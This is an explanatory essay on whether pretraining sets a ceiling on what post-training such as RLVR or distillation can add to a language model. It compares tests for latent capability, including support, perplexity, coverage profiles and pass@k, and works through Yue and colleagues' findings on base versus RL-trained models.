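# Operational definitions of a pretraining ceiling on language model capability

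## What is the claim that pretraining sets a ceiling?

A large language model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. All later training is *post-training*, which turns the base model into a chat assistant, a coding agent or a solver of maths problems. The *ceiling claim* holds that post-training cannot give a model a skill that its base model lacks. On this view, post-training only does *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show a skill it already has. Training that gives a model a new skill is called *teaching*.

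If the claim is true, a developer can learn from the base model alone how far any later training could take it. But whether it is true depends on what "lacks" means, and the people who argue about the claim have used very different tests for whether a model lacks a capability.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, for example, 32,000 entries. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes this loop as ending when the draw produces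 a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax, so that high temperatures even out the probabilities and low ones concentrate them on the highest-scoring tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks fast with length. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9 when its turn comes, that exact answer appears about seven times in ten billion attempts. The model may still be good at the problem, because a great many differently worded answers are also correct. The useful number is the sum over all of them:

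p = Σ P(y | x), taken over every answer y that counts as correct for problem x.

The *per-attempt success probability* is the chance that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. It depends on the model, the prompt wording and the temperature.

### What each kind of training does

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in a document. After "The quick brown fox", the probability of "jumps" should rise. A base model therefore continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and scraps of what looks like web-page text. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, answers in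 two sentences and stops. Both models produce the fact, and cases like this make the ceiling claim attractive.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses that supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. Only the data differ, with fine-tuning using pairs of a prompt and a good response. People can write the responses, or a stronger model can generate them, which is called *distillation*.

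Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on solutions it wrote itself, so it needs no example responses to copy. It relies on a *verifier*, a procedure that takes a problem and an answer and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts this with preference tuning, where a learned judge scores answers for something closer to taste. In a typical RLVR step, the model samples a group of answers to one problem, the verifier marks each, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

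This gives a mechanical reason to expect some sort of ceiling. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, the model has no difference between them to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only training problems that the model already solves 20–80% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) concludes that standard RLVR cannot effectively move a model past its existing limits, because the model never solves the problems beyond them and so has no success to reinforce. The argument is sound for direct practice on a single problem but weaker for training as a whole. All problems share one set of weights, so reward on easy problems can raise p on a hard one that the run never solved, though experiments are needed to measure by how much.

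### Where the claim comes from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early statement of the claim in *LIMA*, calling it the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, roughly their word for post-training, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if post-training is mostly about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a model. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

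Preference votes on assistant-style requests are weak evidence about capabilities in general. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3 8B on the same 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a specific task such as grade-school maths. The task-specific examples worked far better. This could be evidence against the hypothesis, but a defender could reply that 1,000 examples is still tiny and must have surfaced maths ability the model already had. The 2023 wording does not settle which reading is right. The forum essay *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* therefore argues against the corollary, which is concrete enough to refute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of the disagreement to missing definitions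 and supply a formal version based on program length.

Lambert takes a position in between. In what he calls the elicitation theory, the base model determines most of a final model's potential, and post-training extracts it. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed essentially only the post-training. That gain doesn't show whether the new post-training elicited existing skills or taught new ones. Lambert also expects the theory to hold only for light post-training. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR famous, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining, and reinforcement learning's share of compute has since been growing in frontier models.

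RLVR revived the argument. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported that base models match and then outperform their RLVR-trained versions when given hundreds of attempts per problem, and concluded that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability. The opposing side cites ProRL (2025), which, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argues that prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the base model cannot solve even with extensive sampling. The disagreement continues, with Verma titling a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describing the question as still debated.

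### Five slots

Much of the disagreement comes from leaving parts of the claim blank. Written out in full, a ceiling claim has five slots, for a task, a test, a budget, a class of methods and a starting checkpoint:

> If the starting checkpoint fails the test on the task within the budget, then no method in the class, applied to that checkpoint, produces a model that passes with the same test, task and budget.

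The *starting checkpoint* is the model from which a fine-tuning run begins. It may be a base model or one that has already been through some post-training. The *budget* is a stated limit on whatever the test uses, such as samples, tokens, training steps, parameters or bits.

| Slot | Superficial alignment hypothesis (2023) | RLVR dispute (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whatever users ask of an assistant | Maths, code and visual problems with checkable answers |
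| Test for "already in the model" | None stated | At least one correct answer among k samples |
| Budget | "A rather small set of examples" | k up to about 1,000 |
| Methods | Instruction tuning and learning from human feedback | RLVR |
| Starting checkpoint | A pretrained model | Base models for maths, already fine-tuned models for code |

Changing one slot can change whether the claim is true. Suppose the task is competition maths, the test is one correct answer among k samples, the budget is a few hundred samples, and the starting checkpoint is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba. With RLVR in the methods slot, the claim fits Yue and colleagues' finding that the trained model solves no larger a share of the problems than the base model does at that budget. With distillation in the methods slot and the other four unchanged, the result is different. A model fine-tuned from the same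 checkpoint on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved a clearly larger share at every k they plotted, so it solved at least one problem on which the base model failed. The claim is therefore false for post-training in general, even if it is true for RLVR. A person who cites the RLVR result to argue that "fine-tuning only surfaces what was already there" has widened the methods slot from RLVR to all fine-tuning.

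Unstated budgets cause a similar problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting checkpoints at fixed limits on answer length. On problems where the trained models did better under a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and the starting checkpoints scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the starting checkpoints reached 0.80, so much of their apparent lack of skill came from the shorter limit cutting off their answers.

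The starting checkpoint is the part of the claim that people most often misreport. All 20 of Yang's models started from "thinking" models, which had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and the coding runs that Yue and colleagues examined also started from models that had already been post-trained. If RLVR adds nothing to such a checkpoint, the limit was set by pretraining and the post-training that came before RLVR, and it could be well above the base model's limit.

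### Four checks on any definition

The test slot is the hardest to fill. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose to count a behaviour as available if the model can practically produce it under finite budgets. They add that availability is relative to the base model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the compute. That seems right, but it allows many different tests. A ceiling claim is worth arguing about only if its test meets four conditions.

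Some model must be able to fail the test for whether a pretrained model has a skill. If every model passes on every task, no skill is ever lacking, and the claim that post-training cannot supply a lacking skill is true whatever the experimental results.

An untrained model, one whose weights are still random numbers, must not pass the test, or the test is detecting something other than the effects of pretraining. This requirement is stricter than the first. If the test is to give one correct answer in 100 tries at a question with four options, a model that picks the same wrong option every time will fail, but random guessing will almost always pass. Benchmarks with low pass marks have the same weakness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 with random weights. Their best result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was 1.1%,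 against 67.6% when they started from the pretrained weights. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, the model with random weights still reached 26.6%, so it would pass a 25% mark there despite failing the same mark on GSM8K.

The test must be one that can be run before the fine-tuning whose result it is supposed to limit. Otherwise the reasoning is circular: the model can do the task after training, so the skill must have been latent, so training only surfaced it. A test that measures how likely the starting checkpoint was to write the fine-tuned model's answers has a milder form of this problem. Those answers don't exist until fine-tuning is over, so the test can explain a result but can't predict it.

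A claim about a ceiling must state its sampling budget. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of samples, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution, so their argument depends on base models succeeding within about a thousand. No principle dictates which number to choose, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead report how performance changes as the budget grows. Either practice is fine, but if the budget is left out, a critic who finds a failure can always be told that more samples would have produced a success.

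### Four problems

A hypothetical starting checkpoint attempts four maths problems. Its probability of success per attempt is 0.3 on the easiest, 0.002 on the next, 10⁻⁹ on the third and 10⁻⁴⁰ on the last. Which of these problems can the model already solve?

Hardly anyone would deny that the model can solve the problem on which each sample has a 0.3 chance of being correct. An RLVR step that samples eight answers to this problem will find at least one correct answer 94% of the time, and it is the only one of the four problems that would pass the usual filter for success rates of 20–80%. On the 0.002 problem, a group of eight contains a correct answer about once in 63 steps. Whether the model appears able to solve that problem depends on whether it is sampled once or a few thousand times.

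For the one-in-a-billion problem, a success would turn up in about one group in 125 million. An ordinary run would not produce one, though a very large sampling effort might. The 10⁻⁴⁰ problem has a probability of success greater than zero, but it is out of reach of any sampling effort. A machine drawing a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have drawn about 4 × 10²⁶, with roughly four chances in a hundred trillion of having found a correct one. Random guessing does about as well, since picking nine tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 yields one particular nine-token answer with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴¹.

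## Is a non-zero probability of success enough?

Under the most lenient test, a skill is "already in the model" if the base model has any chance of writing a correct answer. This means that a correct answer must lie in the model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. People often say that reinforcement learning can only reweight outputs that the base model could already produce, and they are using this test unless they add a probability threshold.

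### Every model passes

With z for a token's score, the softmax formula is

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a non-zero probability, and so does any answer built from those tokens. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same observation about every finite completion. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it also holds for an untrained model.

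A program that ignores its prompt and draws each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 will write a particular 500-token proof of a theorem with probability (10⁻⁵)⁵⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰. Even if there were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ correct proofs of that length, the probability of writing one of them would be only 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. If any non-zero probability of success is enough, this program can prove the theorem, and it can also write a compiler and translate Finnish.

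The test therefore breaks two of the conditions for a useful definition, because no model can fail it and an untrained model passes. Everything a pretrained model can do also had a positive probability under the random weights from which pretraining began. Anyone who accepts a non-zero probability as proof that fine-tuning only elicits capabilities, and teaches nothing, has to say the same of pretraining, and then has no particular reason to treat the pretrained model as the ceiling.

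### Decoder settings can create real zeros

In practice, software often doesn't sample from the full softmax. At each step, *top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give every other token zero probability. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both sampled with top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 0.6, so a model in their experiments could have had exactly zero chance of writing some answers.

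These zeros depend heavily on the sampling settings. Suppose that at one step of a solution the softmax gives 0.90 to a token that leads to a dead end, 0.06 to the token that begins the only workable approach, and 0.04 to a third token. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps the workable token, because it takes the first two tokens to reach 0.95. At temperature 0.6, the first token's probability rises to 0.98, so top-p keeps only that token and the model's chance of solving the problem is exactly zero. If fine-tuning then moved the workable token's temperature-1 probability from 0.06 to 0.15, at the first token's expense, top-p would keep it again, and the support test would count this as a new skill. Raising the temperature back to 1 would have the same effect without any training.

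Finite numerical precision also produces zeros. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a positive value much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest score gets a probability of exactly zero. In a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a token with probability 10⁻⁸ is in the support at 32 bits but not at 16. The proof with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ can still be generated in both formats, because the program draws one token at a time and never has to store the product of the token probabilities.

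Truncation and rounding make the test non-trivial because they can give a correct answer zero probability, but the resulting ceiling depends on the decoder as well as the model. Wu and colleagues accept this and define a model's success probability under a stated decoding protocol, including the temperature and any truncation. This is the right way to report an experiment, but it gives no reason to think that a skill missing at top-p 0.95 is also missing from the weights.

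### A theorem that sounds like a ceiling

There is a mathematical result that looks like a proof of the ceiling claim. Many reinforcement learning methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(q/p₀) over outputs drawn from q, where q is the trained model's distribution and p₀ is the reference model's. Training then aims to maximise

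E_q[R] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Li and Liu derive this with a Lagrange multiplier, but rearranging the terms is quicker. Taking logarithms of the formula for q\* gives R = β(log q\* − log p₀ + log Z). Substituting that into the objective cancels the p₀ terms and leaves

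β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at q = q\*.

Since q\* is p₀ multiplied by a positive factor, it is zero exactly where p₀ is zero, so this kind of reinforcement learning can never produce an output to which the reference model assigns zero probability. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the same restriction from the penalty alone, which is finite only if the trained distribution is zero wherever the reference is zero. The result is correct but has little bearing on language models, because without truncation p₀ is positive everywhere.

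What matters is how far the formula can move probability within the support. Li and Liu compare two behaviours, a and b:

log(q\*(a)/q\*(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

Let a be a correct solution with a prior probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and let b be a near-certain wrong answer with a reward of 0. The first term on the right is about −13.8, so a overtakes b only if 1/β exceeds 13.8, which means β must be below about 0.072. The probability of the correct solution rises abruptly around that value, from about 2% at β = 0.1 to 99.8% at β = 0.05. A benchmark score could therefore jump even though training only reweighted outputs the model could already produce.

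The effect also accumulates if developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one, as the ProRL training recipe does. Two full rounds at β = 0.1 multiply the odds by as much as one round at β = 0.05.

With a small enough β, the formula can make even a very unlikely success likely. For example, the uniform program writes the proof with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰, but at any β below about 0.00017, the optimum writes it more often than all other outputs combined. No real training run would reach that optimum, because it takes every possible output into account, whereas a real run must sample a success before it can learn from it.

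The formula also describes real runs only loosely. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty when they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. When they tested a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same, but the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was much lower. In the formula, β = 0.001 lets a reward of 1 multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty would barely affect the ideal optimum. Wu and colleagues prove that when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the ideal update cannot lower the chance of success on any problem, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Yet trained models fail on some problems that their starting checkpoints could solve.

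The theorem no longer applies once the test includes a threshold. Suppose a skill counts as present only when its probability exceeds one in a thousand. The one-in-a-million solution starts below that threshold, and the ideal update at β = 0.1 raises its probability to 2%, well above it. The proof that reinforcement learning cannot add anything works only if any non-zero probability counts, and by that standard every skill is already present before reinforcement learning begins.

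### Low perplexity does not put a solution within reach

Yue and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that the trained model's solutions were already in the base model, based on *perplexity*. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 1.1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.91. For two problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RLVR-trained version, then computed the perplexity of both sets under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate the trained model's responses.

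A low perplexity doesn't show that the base model is likely to write a solution, because perplexity is an average per token. If a solution of 4,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1.1, its probability is 1.1⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁶. The average can also hide one unlikely but essential step. Suppose the base model gives 3,999 of the tokens a probability of 1 and the remaining token, which introduces the key idea, a probability of one in a billion. The perplexity of the whole solution is then about 1.005, close to the minimum of 1, but the base model would write it only about once in a billion attempts.

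The tiny probability doesn't show that the base model lacks the capability either, because any particular long text is improbable and the model may have many other ways to write a correct solution.

A better quantity is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same text. If the trained model gives a solution probability 10⁻¹⁶⁴ and the base model gives it 10⁻¹⁶⁶, the base model needs about 100 times as many attempts to produce it, and the length no longer matters. The ratio also gives a guarantee. Suppose that for every correct answer to a problem, the trained model's probability is at most N times the base model's. Adding up over all the correct answers gives

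p(base) ≥ p(trained) / N

where p is the per-attempt success probability. If the trained model solves the problem half the time and N is 100, the base model must succeed at least once in 200 attempts on average.

Small differences in perplexity between the base and trained models correspond to very different probability ratios. If a 4,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.100 under the base model and 1.099 under the trained model, the trained model is about 38 times as likely to produce it. If the perplexity under the trained model is 1.05, the trained model is about 10⁸¹ times as likely to produce it. A plot of overlapping perplexity distributions can't distinguish these cases.

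Perplexity gives some indication of how difficult a problem is for a model. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ProRL's starting checkpoint, which had already been through distillation, on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 to problems from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions. It was 1.17 on problems that only the starting checkpoint solved, 1.41 on problems that only ProRL's trained model solved, and 1.62 on problems that neither solved. This ranking is sensible, but a perplexity such as 1.41 can't be converted into the number of attempts needed to solve a problem.

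Only a small value of the ratio is conclusive. When the ratio is large, the base model is unlikely to write that text, but it might still solve the problem in different words.

### Accessible support

Bare support, meaning a non-zero probability of success, is too weak a criterion, so Li and Liu use *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and divergence from the base model. They call post-training elicitation when it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation when it enlarges the set. They sort the possibilities into four regimes.

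| Regime | Position of the behaviour in the base model | What post-training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common under ordinary sampling | Examples or rewards that make it more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Rare in one attempt but present among many | A signal that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Search, rewards for partial progress, or tools |
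| Unsupported | Probability zero | New data, a stronger base model or a different learning process |

The first two regimes are elicitation. Instruction following and formatting often belong to the first. The second is easy to mistake for creation, because making a rare behaviour common can greatly raise a benchmark score. Li and Liu think the strong cases of reinforcement learning creating a capability belong under barrier-crossing.

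Of the four hypothetical maths problems in the previous section, the one with p = 0.3 falls in the first regime and the one with p = 0.002 in the second. The scheme doesn't determine where the problem with p = 10⁻⁹ belongs. Without truncation or rounding, the unsupported regime is empty, so even the problem with p = 10⁻⁴⁰ isn't strictly unsupported.

A base model's success rate also doesn't distinguish a tail from a barrier. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the model gets each right one time in ten. The chance of a complete solution is 10⁻¹⁰, the same as for a solution that depends on a single one-in-ten-billion step, and no amount of plain sampling would tell the two apart. But if a checker can confirm each step, a search that keeps the correct steps needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all, to finish the ten-step solution. The same search gains nothing on the single-step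 one. The distinction between a tail and a barrier therefore concerns which training methods would help.

Li and Liu say that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no unique estimator. Researchers therefore have to choose the budgets themselves, and their choice can change whether a result counts as creation or elicitation. Suppose fine-tuning raises p on a problem from 0.002 to 0.5. A researcher with a budget of 100 samples has an 82% chance of seeing no success from the base model and may call the result creation. Another with 10,000 samples will almost certainly see a success and call it elicitation. The definition gives no way to decide which of them is right, or how much search should count as equal to how many samples.

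Wu and colleagues propose a narrower version, which counts a question as accessible if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a threshold ε under the stated decoder. This version is definite enough for experiments to contradict it. ε is still arbitrary, but it is a single number that readers can see and change.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build a measure out of the probability ratio. It needs a comparison distribution π, which could be the pretraining data or a policy that does well on some task, and the model π̂ whose reach is in question. The *coverage profile* is

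Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. Despite its name, it measures what the model fails to cover, so low values are good. For example, suppose π writes one solution 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the model gives these two solutions probabilities of 0.03 and 10⁻⁸. The ratios are 30 and ten million. At N = 100 the profile is 0.1, as the model covers the first solution and misses the second. At N = 10 it misses both and the profile is 1.

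The parameter N works like a sampling budget. Chen and colleagues make this precise for *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that a selector, here the true reward, scores highest. If the profile at level M is at most one half, then 2M·log(1/ε) samples suffice to bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of π's. In the example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 920 samples bring the model's expected reward within 0.11 of the comparison policy's.

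The paper also proves a converse and describes good coverage as necessary for best-of-n to succeed. But the converse shows only that, for any model and any n, *some* reward exists for which best-of-n falls short by at least half of Cov at level 2n. The proof constructs a reward that accepts only the responses the model covers badly. A maths checker accepts any correct solution, so a model with poor coverage of one policy's solutions could still do well by writing different ones. The paper also leaves open what minimal conditions reinforcement learning needs.

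The coverage profile does capture something that average measures miss. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the training examples, the correct path followed one rule at every choice, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt determined which rule applied, but in a way too complex for the model to learn at that stage. As training continued, the KL divergence from the data kept improving, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model lost the rarer rule. The checkpoint with the best average fit was therefore not the best for repeated sampling. In a second experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to path length while the coverage profile stayed flat. That growth is the same length problem that undermines the perplexity argument.

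The main difficulty is measuring the coverage profile. Chen and colleagues note that it cannot in general be estimated, because it depends on the probability that the data distribution gives to each response, which is unknown for web text. They note an exception for distillation, where π is a teacher model whose probabilities are available. The same reasoning should apply to comparing a base model with its RLVR-trained version when both sets of weights are open. But this comparison can only be made after the RLVR training, and a useful definition needs a test that can be run before it.

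Even where the profile can be computed, someone has to choose π, N and the level at which to compare responses. The standard version treats every wording as a separate response, so a model can score badly for phrasing a sound argument differently. Chen and colleagues describe an answer-level version that compares only the probabilities of final answers. That is enough when only the answer matters, but it also gives credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. They leave a version based on meaning to future work. The answer-level version also brings back a practical problem, because the probability of a final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Nobody can list all those chains, so researchers usually estimate the sum by sampling the model many times and counting how often it gives that answer.

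## What does success within k attempts show?

Researchers can measure what is "already in the model" by sampling many answers to each problem. *pass@k* is the chance, averaged over the problems in a benchmark, that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The measure comes from code generation, where a computer can run every answer against unit tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

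### From one attempt to k attempts

If one sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Averaging this over the problems gives pass@k. For the hypothetical checkpoint with four maths problems, a budget of 1,024 attempts gives these results:

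| p | Chance of a success in 1,024 attempts | Attempts for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Almost exactly 100% | 2 |
| 0.002 | 87% | 347 |
| 10⁻⁹ | About one in a million | 693 million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | About one in 10³⁷ | 7 × 10³⁹ |

The checkpoint's pass@1 on this tiny benchmark is 7.6% and its pass@1,024 is 47%. For large k, a problem has an even chance of being solved within k attempts when each attempt has about a 0.7/k chance of success. With 1,024 attempts, this gives a soft threshold near 0.0007.

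Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) illustrates this with two models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@10 is 99.9%, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@k is 50% for every k.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

In practice p is unknown. An evaluator could draw exactly k answers per problem and record whether any was correct, but the result would be noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead drew n answers, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones and computed

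1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only wrong ones. With five samples, two of them correct, and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs. The three wrong answers form three of those pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

Substituting the observed success rate, 2/5, for p in the formula gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, but this method gives too low a result on average. It is equivalent to drawing answers with replacement, so the same wrong answer can be drawn twice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k. Their formula is unbiased because any k of the n independent samples are themselves k independent samples. They are therefore all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and averaging over every selection of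 k samples leaves that expected value unchanged.

When n equals k, the formula gives 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues' argument about a ceiling depends most on the right-hand end of each curve, where k is largest. They set n to that k, so the result there is a count of solved problems, with no averaging over selections to reduce the noise.

### What zero successes establish

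If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So when a model fails all n attempts, p is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the bound is 0.0029.

That number is low, but it isn't zero. A model would fail all 1,024 attempts 13% of the time on the 0.002 problem, and almost always on the 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴⁰ problems. A record of 1,024 failures looks the same in all three cases. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion straight failures.

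The textbook confidence interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, has zero width when there are no successes, wrongly implying that p is certain to be 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals can perform badly in small evaluations and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. For no successes in 1,024 attempts, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.0037.

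The same difficulty applies to whole benchmarks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) considers the share of problems that a model could solve, meaning those with p above zero. Counts of successes give an informative lower bound on that share. But if the model fails every attempt at some problems, the upper bound stays close to 100%, because each of them might have a small positive p.

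### How Yue and colleagues tested RLVR

Yue and colleagues compared released RLVR models with their starting checkpoints on maths and code. Most of the training runs used GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others in its group.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | RLVR-trained version | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Base models: Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRLZoo models | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
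| Maths | Base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero-7B, DAPO-32B | AIME24 |
| Code | Already fine-tuned: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | CodeR1-Zero | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Code | Already fine-tuned: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | LiveCodeBench |
| Visual maths | Already fine-tuned: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Their own run on geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the maths rows bear directly on a ceiling set by pretraining.

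They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, or about 32,000 for DeepCoder and its starting checkpoint. The largest k was 128 for most of the maths benchmarks and 1,024 for AIME24 and AMC23, which are small sets of competition problems. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text when prompted this way. This handicap probably exaggerates RLVR's advantage at k = 1, and it makes the base models' success at large k more impressive.

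Using one temperature for every k could also distort the comparison. Chen, Tworek and colleagues had found that the best temperature for one Codex model was 0.2 at k = 1 but 0.8 at k = 100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. Yue and colleagues therefore tried other temperatures. The base model got worse above 1.0, while the trained model changed little.

### The curves cross

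With one attempt per problem, the RLVR-trained models were well ahead. As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME24, Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them. The code and visual comparisons showed the same pattern. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a much stronger RLVR model from Mistral, and reported that their conclusion still held.

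Curves like these cross when training concentrates success on fewer problems. On a benchmark of 100 problems, for example, a base model might have p = 0.05 for 80 problems and p = 0 for the other 20. After training, it might have p = 0.9 for 60 problems and p = 0 for 40. Pass@1 rises from 4% to 54%, but the base model is ahead from k = 28 on, and at k = 128 it leads by 80% to 60%. Qwen2.5-7B's results on Minerva changed in roughly this way. After RLVR, more problems had success rates near 1, fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of 0.

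The ideal reinforcement learning update can't lower the chance of success on any problem, so the losses need another explanation. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes them to the small number of answers that each training step samples. Updates from other problems make the model's output less varied, and they can nearly eliminate a rare correct approach before the run samples it. Reduced variety at the sampling stage explains only part of the losses. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

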